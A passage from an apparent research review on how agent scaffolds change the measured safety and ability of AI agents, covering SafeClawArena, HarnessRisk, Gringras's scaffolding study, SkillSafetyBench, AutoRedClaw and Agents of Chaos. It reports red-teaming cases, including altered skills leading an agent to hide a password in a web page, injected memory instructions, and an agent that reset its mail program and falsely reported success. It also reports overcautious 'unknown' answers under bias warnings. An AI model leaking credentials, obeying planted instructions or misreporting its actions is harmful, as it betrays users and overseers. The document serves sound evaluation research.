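By the same calculation as for HarnessRisk, the model accounts for 50% of the variation and the scaffold for 21%, with a remainder of 29%. Almost all of the scaffold's share and the remainder comes from SeClaw. If the table included only OpenClaw and NemoClaw, the model's share would be 99%, and a group that tested only those two could have concluded that the scaffold hardly matters. Testing GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw and SeClaw could have led to the conclusion that the scaffold matters more than anything else.

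Malicious plugins succeeded in every attempt in OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with all five models. They never succeeded in SeClaw, because it does not load plugins that come with skills. The scaffold alone determined whether these attacks succeeded. Better training could not have changed the result, since the plugin runs without any input from the model.

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this protection takes away a way of extending the agent that OpenClaw's users have. SeClaw also offers fewer settings, which makes six of the ten attacks on the configuration impossible but leaves less room to adapt the agent. The drop from 70% to 22% for GPT-5.4 therefore comes partly from removing features, and it does not show that the active protections would work as well in a scaffold that kept those features.

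A list of a scaffold's protections is a poor guide to how safe the scaffold is, because some of the active protections did very little. SeClaw's memory checks should stop certain attacks, but averaged over the five models, those attacks succeeded only about one percentage point less often in SeClaw than in OpenClaw.

SeClaw did not help every model either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall rate barely changed, but its rate for prompt injection rose from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues trace some of SeClaw's problems to its more structured tools. In OpenClaw, an agent writes a notification as free text and can leave out a password. SeClaw's notification tool has a required message field, and some models that left passwords out in OpenClaw put them in that field.

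Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same overall attack success rate in all three scaffolds, but the rates for two kinds of attack differed widely. Attacks through malicious extensions succeeded in 18% of cases in SeClaw and 54% in OpenClaw, while attacks on memory and settings succeeded in 32% of cases in SeClaw and 10% in OpenClaw. With this model, OpenClaw could be safer than SeClaw for someone whose agent runs for months and installs nothing. A crossed study should therefore report the rate for each kind of attack as well as the overall rate.

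### Pass rates and tokens

Scaffolds also affect how well agents do harmless work, and so how often they reach a hazard. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. The share of tasks each model solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. With so few tasks, only the 8-point difference came close to statistical significance.

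The number of tokens differed far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns:

| | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

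The 40-fold gap may partly reflect differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. With Qwen, Goose's figure comes to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn, which leaves little room for the instructions and earlier conversation that normally go with every call. Goose reports only a combined total for input and output, which may omit repeated text that the other scaffolds count. Vats and Golev say the ratio is robust because it relies on totals, but they also call differences in token accounting a likely contributor.

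The scaffolds also failed in different ways. When Goose got stuck, it usually stopped. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was similar with both models, so the scaffolds probably caused it.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run unchanged. Without the repeats, all of those changed outcomes would have looked like effects of the scaffold.

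No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. A few pairings of scaffold and model still showed large gaps. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the larger set was 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds', apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's. Costs differed by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

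A poor adapter between the scaffold and the test can produce a much larger gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Safety researchers who write an adapter for each scaffold, as Bai and colleagues did, run the same risk, though the high task completion rates in HarnessRisk suggest that its adapters worked.

By contrast, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. They analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

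The two results are compatible because the studies compared different kinds of scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared one general scaffold with others designed for a single benchmark, while Liu and Han compared three finished coding tools on the work they were built for. Most scaffolds in the leaderboard data appear on only one benchmark, so Gundlach and colleagues had to use a statistical model to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

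### Rating the model or the pair

There is a good case that the model matters most, because it accounts for the largest share of the variation in both crossed safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in all three of SafeClawArena's scaffolds, and Kimi K2.6 had the highest in all three of HarnessRisk's. A model's average over several scaffolds is useful evidence for someone who has to choose a model without knowing which scaffold it will run in.

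The averages can still mislead anyone who already has a scaffold. GPT-5.4's average attack success rate in SafeClawArena is 53.8%, but its rate in each of the three scaffolds was far from that. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lower average, 48.4%, but in SeClaw attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against GPT-5.4. Bai and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues all conclude that a safety rating should apply to a model and scaffold together.

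MiniMax M3 has the lowest average rate in HarnessRisk, and it is the best choice in OpenClaw and Hermes. In Nanobot, however, its rate is 26.8%, compared with 12.6% for GLM-5.2. In SafeClawArena, Claude Opus 4.6 is the best choice in every scaffold tested. The average is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but it is not good enough for approving a particular system, where an error of 14 points could matter a great deal.

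Models and scaffolds interact strongly enough that a claim about a model should rest on tests in at least two unrelated scaffolds. OpenClaw and NemoClaw are related, so testing in those two is not enough. Running two models in two scaffolds on HarnessRisk's 128 cases, with three repeats, takes 1,536 runs, a third of the number needed for all twelve combinations. That is enough to detect an interaction as large as GLM-5.2's, but not one of 8 or 9 points.

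## Telling a change in behaviour from a change in measurement

A scaffold can change a model's safety score without making the model behave more or less safely. It may drop part of a question before the model receives it, or return answers in a form that the scoring script parses incorrectly. Running every model in every scaffold does not reveal such faults, because it shows which combination produced each score but does not check that the score is correct.

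*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the most detailed example. David Gringras, at Harvard, preregistered the main study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The October 2026 version corrects many earlier figures and drops 2,000 answers credited to Gemini 3 Pro that had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The same questions asked four ways

Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. Each model answered each question in four set-ups:

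- **Direct access:** a single call with the question.
- **ReAct:** a loop of up to five steps with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls (the workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

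The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias. AIMS's *BBQ*, a Stanford page on the benchmark, explains that each question is asked once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions test whether a model adopts the user's opinion. The fourth set combines XSTest and OR-Bench, with 375 harmless requests the model should answer and 125 harmful ones it should refuse.

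A script scored the first three benchmarks, which are multiple-choice, and an LLM judge scored the fourth. After exclusions, 60,112 scored runs remained.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that a scaffold has no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that a study can miss a real effect because it has too few cases or too much variation. Equivalence testing instead checks whether any effect is too small to matter.

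The researcher first chooses a margin. Gringras chose 2 percentage points, as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. If Δ is the true difference between a scaffold and direct access, the test tries to reject two hypotheses:

Δ ≤ −2 and Δ ≥ 2

If the researcher can reject both, they can treat the two set-ups as equivalent for practical purposes. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that, with the usual 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

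Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time with direct access, 75.1% in ReAct and 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold. The 90% intervals for the differences from direct access were −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both scaffolds passed. Both differences were statistically significant but small enough to be negligible. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

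Equivalence tests with a narrow margin need a lot of data. Lakens's formula, applied to a rate of 75% and assuming no true difference, gives

n ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 8,000

independent answers per set-up for an 80% chance of passing. Gringras had about 15,000. An agent benchmark with a few hundred runs per scaffold cannot support a claim this precise. The margin also has to suit the baseline. Two points is a small change at 75%, but at 98% it would double the number of failures.

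The averages hide much larger changes on individual benchmarks:

| Change from direct access, in points | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |

Only four of the twelve comparisons passed the test. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel out. The map-reduce drop also depends on the mix of questions, and would be about 5 points if all four benchmarks counted equally.

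Map-reduce's interval for sycophancy, from −1.5 to +2.1, includes zero but extends just past the equivalence margin, so the data show neither an effect nor equivalence.

Many outcomes can change between scaffolds even when their overall scores on a benchmark differ only slightly. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran the same Qwen model on 570 cases in two scaffolds, Qwen Code and Inspect. The outcome differed in 134 cases, of which 75 succeeded only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect, so the success rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.

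The drop in BBQ score under the multi-agent scaffold seems to be a real change in behaviour, but "less safe" describes it poorly. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions the context answers, and rose slightly on unanswerable ones. The critic is told to look for bias, among other faults, which may push the model towards answering "unknown" even when the context contains the answer.

A further experiment supports this. Gringras kept a chain of four calls fixed and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Neutral wording changed BBQ accuracy by at most 4 points, while strong warnings about bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. On the settled questions, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, which shows excessive caution rather than greater prejudice.

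### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose a question describes two people at a bus stop without revealing which of them was rude, and offers three answers: the first person, the second person, or not enough information. Map-reduce might split this into two sub-questions, one about what the passage contains and one about who was rude. The worker that gets the second sub-question receives nothing else, so it lacks the "not enough information" option. The final call receives the original question and its options, but also the workers' answers, one of which may already name a person.

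Gringras logged the text the workers received and found markers for the answer options in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 prompts. Longer reasoning alone did not reproduce the drop. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step with the question intact, scores on a set of 200 questions changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

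The more direct test was to put the options back. Gringras built a version of map-reduce that added them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and ran it on questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. The June 2026 version of the paper gives these rates of safe answers:

| Model | Share of loss recovered | Direct access | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
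| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73% | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

For three of the five models, most of the loss came from the missing options. The June version attributes the rest to disrupted reasoning, but some of it could have come from the workers still lacking the other parts of the original question. In a small test with DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce chain lost 28 points, while one from the LangChain library, whose workers also see the original question, lost only 4. The two chains probably differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

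The October version makes a narrower claim than the June one. The repaired scaffold ran on only two of the four benchmarks, so the results don't show how much of the 7.3-point drop came from lost options and how much came from worse reasoning.

### What question format does to a score

Because the options had been lost, Gringras tested how much the format of a question matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without options.

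| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the format changed the score by roughly 5 to 20 points. The change was well above map-reduce's average effect of 7.3 points on sycophancy and somewhat below it on the other two. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form to Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar reversals among three small models.

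These gaps do not explain the map-reduce drop, though. Safety scores were higher without options, whereas map-reduce lowered them on BBQ and TruthfulQA. This is probably because an open-ended answer needs no conversion, while map-reduce has to convert its workers' open answers into one of the option letters. The format experiment also sent the full question to every call, so it did not reproduce the loss of options inside a scaffold.

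The gap is not purely an effect of question format either, because the scoring changed too. A script compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones using a separate rubric for each benchmark. If the judge accepts vague answers from a model that would have chosen the wrong letter, the open-ended score rises even though the model's views are the same.

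The control was supposed to detect a lenient judge, but it contained only ten questions. Five models and two set-ups gave 100 answers per format, so the one-point gap is a single answer. A judge could also be strict about facts and lenient about bias. GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of answers from the main experiment and agreed with 90% of the original scores, but the sample included none of the open-ended answers in question. The June version describes another check, of 30 open-ended BBQ answers, as an expert manual audit, but according to the October version, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent did it.

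The BBQ results show how uncertain these gaps are. Gringras first reported a 16.2-point gap between formats, with 83.0% safe answers in multiple-choice form. In the October version, the multiple-choice rate is 94.3% and the gap is 4.8 points. The open-ended rate did not change. Blinded human scoring of both formats would be a better test.

### Why the scaffold's share of the variance is so small

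Gringras also calculated that the benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation in the scored answers, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The scaffold's share was 19% in HarnessRisk, but much of the difference comes from how the shares were calculated.

The HarnessRisk share describes variation among twelve average rates. Gringras's share describes variation among individual answers, each either safe or unsafe, and 77.6% of that is variation within a single combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The variance of the four set-ups' average rates is about 0.00086, and the variance of individual answers at an overall rate of 73.65% is 0.7365 × 0.2635, so the scaffold's share is roughly

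0.00086 / (0.7365 × 0.2635) ≈ 0.4%

An extra failure every 14 questions therefore has almost no effect on this measure. Small shares are common in such calculations. Liu and Han cite one in which even the choice of agent explained less than 3% of the variation in outcomes.

For the five models with results on all four benchmarks, applying the HarnessRisk method to Gringras's average rates gives shares of 53% for the model, 29% for the scaffold and 18% for the remainder. Without map-reduce, the scaffold's share falls below 1%.

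Gringras's small share is not evidence that scaffolds matter little for agents, because it comes from question-and-answer benchmarks, which give the model no tools to misuse. The only harm a model can do in these tests is pick a biased answer, and the scaffold cannot give it access to a password or block a payment. When agents act, the scaffold determines which harmful actions are possible. *Harness Matters* (2026) found a highly significant scaffold effect in web agents under attack, and an interaction between scaffold and model.

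It does not even show that scaffolds matter little for answering questions, because opposite effects can cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resisting the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4 Maverick's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models rose by 0.4 points.

Part of the explanation may be how much the workers learned about the user. Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Both models were more sycophantic when these details appeared. This is only a correlation, but it raises the same problem as an agent that fails before it meets a hazard, because a worker that never learns the user's opinion is under no pressure to agree with it.

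### Limits of the study

Claude Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software and was also one of the six models tested. Choices about prompts or answer formats could have favoured it without anyone noticing. Leaving Opus 4.6 out of the results reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding still holds, but the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer significant. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Repeating the study with software built using a different model would be a stronger check.

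The ReAct result applies to a very light scaffold, which called the model again only after a tool call. Only 24% of the logged ReAct runs contained a tool call. In the others, the scaffold did little more than change the prompt, so the scores unsurprisingly barely moved. Gringras also wrote all three scaffolds, and a different critic prompt or way of splitting questions could give different results.

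A configuration error limited every set-up to 1,024 tokens of output, although the plan allowed the scaffolds 2,048. This may have cut off some longer answers. The study did not test deception, sabotage or other harms that depend on an agent's actions.

### Three checks for artefacts

The researcher should save the exact text of every model call and compare a sample from each scaffold side by side. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found that no model ever chose "unknown" on BBQ because the program that loaded the questions had left out the answer options. The error looked like a dramatic increase in bias. The order of the text also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that moving an instruction about the output format changed how often models gave in to a user. The log should also record which model answered, since a provider may have substituted another one.

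Rescoring the same answers with a second method can help separate a change in behaviour from a change in measurement. In one comparison, a script read the pronoun "I" at the start of an answer as option I, which inflated the gap between two frameworks to 48 points. Correcting the script reduced it to 15. For one effect on DeepSeek V3.2, a keyword search for refusals suggested a 14.2-point drop, while scoring by an LLM judge showed a 3.6-point rise. Results can also depend on how unreadable answers are scored. In map-reduce, 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers were unreadable. Counting them as unsafe gives a drop of 14.7 points, and excluding them gives a drop of 10.7.

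Such differences can arise even between expert groups. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's February 2026 post about the study, describes a joint exercise in which American, British and Singaporean testers got different results from the same model on the same mathematics benchmark. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed.

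Researchers can restore what the scaffold removed and run the test again. If the score recovers, the missing content caused at least part of the change. The repaired version should differ in nothing else, but this is hard to achieve, and Gringras's version included an extra instruction. Missing content can also affect tests of ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the scaffold preserved the relevant context throughout the run.

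A drop in a score may reflect a real problem even if repairing the scaffold restores the score. Losing lettered answer options is mostly a problem for the test, because people rarely attach them to their questions. But if a scaffold drops a user's warning not to delete a folder and the agent then deletes it, the same thing can happen to a real user. Restoring the warning would show whether its absence caused the deletion, but the unrepaired scaffold would still be dangerous.

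## Judging whether results apply to current products

A scaffold that drops a user's warning when it shortens a conversation endangers only people who use that scaffold or another program that shortens conversations in the same way. Anyone who finds this fault in SWE-agent therefore has to check whether Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw has it too.

The cause of a finding is a better guide than its size to whether it applies to current products. In SafeClawArena, malicious plugins always succeeded in OpenClaw because the gateway ran their code without involving the model. Any product that loads untrusted code this way has the same weakness, whichever model it uses. The drop in GPT-4o's refusals inside OpenHands is harder to generalize because it may depend on the model's training, the prompt in that version of OpenHands, or both. Exact percentages are the least likely to hold in other products,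 since GLM-5.2's attack success rate differed fourfold between two scaffolds on the same cases.

The choice of scaffold also affects tests of dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenCode, using the same model, prompt, tools and budget. Claude Code solved 31 of 70 tasks and OpenCode solved 20, so a group that tested only OpenCode would have underestimated the model. Applying a standard correction to OpenCode's scores would not fix this, because OpenCode did slightly better than Claude Code on the Windows tasks.

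### From university scaffolds to products

In 2026, many academic groups began testing the products themselves, mainly Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. These come with the permissions, memory, extensions and filters that users get.

Testing an actual product is more realistic, but the results are harder to explain. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging tasks, Claude Code passed 56.1% of the tasks, while the best model in the researchers' own sandboxed scaffold passed 29.8%. But Claude Code could also install any software, so the researchers reported its result separately.

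Researchers who test a current product also lose some control over its parts. Claude Code has a launch setting that disables individual tools, but Codex has none, according to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). In Codex, the researchers could only instruct the model not to use certain tools. The model called the forbidden editing tool less than 1% of the time, but it could have made the same edits through the command line, and those would not have been counted. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment in an open scaffold such as OpenHands, where the restriction would not depend on the model's compliance.

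Hidden prompts need not prevent researchers from studying a product, because they can record the requests it sends to the model. *Step-Zero Attack* (2026) did this by placing a program between each scaffold and the model to save every request. It tested seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent, with six models each. To make this work, the researchers translated between three message formats, set reasoning effort to high, replaced images with a text notice and approved every tool call automatically. These choices make the comparison fairer but make each product less like the one on a user's computer.

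A recording program cannot capture what happens on the provider's side, such as a filter that stops a run. It also cannot capture the internal activations of a closed model, which Pan and colleagues needed for their work on tool descriptions.

### Four products on SkillSafetyBench

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four command-line products with 155 attacks. In each attack, the user asks for something harmless, and the hostile material is in a skill or in the files around it. In one example, the user asks for a web page with a stock chart, and an altered skill describes a file of login details as information to include in the export. Codex with GPT-5.5 built the page and put the password in a hidden part of the page's code.

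Each case has its own rule-based checker. On three of the combinations, an LLM judge that had not seen the checkers' verdicts agreed with them in 93% to 94% of cases.

| Product | Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
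| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

Only GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 ran in two products. Moving GLM-5.1 from Claude Code to Codex added 26 successful attacks, or 16.8 percentage points. Moving MiniMax-M2.7 the same way removed one. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between these two changes would be

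0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.077 = 0.174 ± 0.151

so the effect of the product probably does depend on the model, though the size of that dependence is very uncertain. The 155 cases come from only 47 original tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

The low rate for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 seems due in large part to the model, since the other two models had rates of about 34% in the same product. The same comparison isn't possible for Gemini CLI or Kimi Code CLI, because each ran with only one model.

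In a few runs of Codex with GPT-5.5, a filter at the provider, separate from both the model and the scaffold, detected a possible cybersecurity risk and stopped the run. Jin and colleagues counted these attacks as unsuccessful. That is reasonable for judging how safe the product is today, but a researcher studying the model should count such runs separately.

The team also ran 60 of the cases three times in Codex with GPT-5.4. The totals were steady, at 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks, but the results for single risk areas varied more. For example, attacks on the agent's output succeeded in 2 of 10 cases in the first run and 6 of 10 in each of the others. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than a breakdown of each product's weak points by risk area.

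### AutoRedClaw and the choice of attacks

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write attacks together with the files and websites they need. Its benchmark contains 330 cases built from the system's output. In 150 "inject" cases, the attacker tries to get a false instruction into the agent's memory, settings or skills. In 150 "trigger" cases, the instruction is already there, and the benchmark tests whether the agent acts on it. The remaining 30 are ordinary prompt injections.

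| Product and model | Inject: attack success | Inject: tasks completed | Trigger: attack success | Trigger: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 76.0% | 44.7% | 52.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

Codex and Claude Code each ran only with their own maker's model, so the gap between them could come from the model or the scaffold. The comparison of Claude Code with OpenClaw is more useful because the model is the same. Attacks succeeded less than half as often in Claude Code, but this may be partly because it also completed fewer of the users' tasks.

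Codex and Claude Code may not have run on all 150 cases. A rate of 65.0% is impossible with 150 cases, whereas all eight figures for the two products are possible with 60. Sixty cases would match two of the five places where the benchmark plants instructions, perhaps the ones that coding products share with OpenClaw. If so, the comparison with OpenClaw mixes a difference between products with a difference between attacks.

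The team's case selection also raises the rates. The team tried each generated attack on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and kept those that worked, about 20% of the inject cases and 46% of the trigger cases. The benchmark therefore measures how often attacks that worked on one agent also work on another, not how often a typical attack succeeds. Jin and colleagues avoided this by keeping attacks that had failed in their trials.

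Selection probably also explains part of the contrast with AgentDojo, where attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time. Even so, at rates that low, AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer distinguish between these models, and a group that relied on them might conclude that prompt injection was solved.

A product's rank depends heavily on the kind of attack. Codex looks worse than Claude Code in both SkillSafetyBench and AutoRedClaw, but *HarnessSafe* (2026) gives Codex the best overall safety score of seven products, 62.3 to Claude Code's 58.7. In the skills category, though, Codex came last with 47.0 and Claude Code first with 70.0. Codex's poor result on SkillSafetyBench may therefore reflect a weakness with skills and be a poor guide to how it handles other risks.

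### Twenty researchers and six OpenClaw agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) replaced fixed test cases with two weeks in which twenty AI researchers talked to six OpenClaw agents and tried to mislead them. Four of the agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6, all on separate virtual machines. They had email accounts, persistent memory, a command line and access to Discord, a group chat service.

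A researcher who did not own the agent Ash emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, and after asking twice for confirmation, it reset its whole mail program and reported success, though the reset had cut off its own access to email. In another case, an outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

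An exercise like this is good at finding failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. One clear case proves that a failure is possible, and Shapira and colleagues claim no more than that. They did not try to estimate how often the agents failed, and nobody could do so from these results, because the researchers chose their own targets, built on each other's ideas and pursued whatever looked promising. The results also cannot be used to rank Kimi K2.5 against Claude Opus 4.6, since the agents had different owners and met different people.

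A lack of failures would have been weak evidence of safety. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

and a determined attacker could make far more than 100 attempts.

OpenClaw's makers say that the program is not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message it. Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored this advice and removed the default limits on tools. Their results apply to people who deploy OpenClaw just as loosely. Someone who runs it alone with the default settings still faces hostile emails and web pages, but not strangers who can message it directly.

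The software also changed during the study. Scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February, so the agents could do less on their own before then.

### Products that change during a study

A product can behave differently from one week to the next while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. It removed the line on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

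Anthropic was measuring coding quality, but each of these changes could also affect a safety test. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may lose its reason for leaving a file alone. A group that tested Claude Code in March and again in May might have attributed a difference in results to a new model.

Open products change quickly too. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source coding scaffolds, including Codex and OpenHands, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They ran 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With 50 tasks, the researchers could have missed a modest change in either direction.

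Even the way a product enforces safety can change. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven scaffolds, reports that Codex relied on operating-system restrictions, while Claude Code relied on layers of review. Between the study's two snapshots of the code, Codex added a classifier much like one of Claude Code's layers. An explanation of how the two products differ may therefore hold for only a few months.

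The model can change unnoticed as well. In Claude Code, the short name "opus" always refers to the current Opus model, so two groups that use it on different days may test different models. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that an agent set to "opus" declined to answer 32% of the challenges to posts on one forum, compared with 7% for an agent fixed to Opus 4.7. The paper attributes most of the gap to the scaffold and prompt, but its table lists the "opus" agent under Opus 4.6, so the model may be the cause. The 32% figure also has a margin of error of 15 points either way.

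### What the OpenHands redesign did to older scores

University scaffolds also change. The 2025 redesign of OpenHands replaced the version that many safety studies had used, now called V0, with V1.

In OpenHands V0, the agent and the container for its tools were separate processes, and a crash in one could corrupt the session if the other kept running. Running tools directly on the user's machine required a second copy of much of the code. In V1, the agent and its tools share one process by default, and isolation is optional. Two papers can therefore both report results "in OpenHands" even though one agent ran in a container and the other ran directly on an ordinary computer.

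V0 also kept the agent, applications and benchmarks in one codebase. Academic groups had contributed many benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues report that the software these needed often conflicted and made the main program fragile. They moved the agent into a separate library that the applications now share, and the benchmarks into their own repository, where the maintainers had to adapt them to V1 individually.

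The order of events in a run also became more predictable in V1. OpenHands's maintainers explain in a blog post about the redesign that V0's message system gave few guarantees about the order in which messages arrived. V1 runs each conversation step by step.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the agent was still as capable in V1. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0% of the problems in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64.6% to 72.8%, which they attribute to V1's support for extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting. Sonnet 4.5's scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the model and scaffold have the same names.

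These benchmarks measured ability, so they do not show whether safety stayed the same. There is some reason to expect a change. Over 15 days when both versions served real users, OpenHands itself caused 30 failures per 1,000 conversations in the newer version, compared with 78 in the older one. If failures fell by the same amount in benchmark runs, up to 4.8 more runs per 100 would reach the hazard. An agent that acts unsafely in half of those runs would cause harm in up to 2.4 more runs per 100, even if its behaviour had not changed.

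Anyone comparing a new model with OpenAgentSafety's 2025 results should first rerun one of the old models in OpenHands V1. The new model can also be run in the old code, which is still available. According to its documentation, OpenHands has archived the legacy repository and no longer actively maintains the command-line version.

### A frozen scaffold or the current product

The best argument for keeping an old academic scaffold unchanged is that it makes results comparable over time. Other groups can repeat a test on a new model years later, which nobody can do with a product once its maker has withdrawn the old version or changed a filter on its servers.

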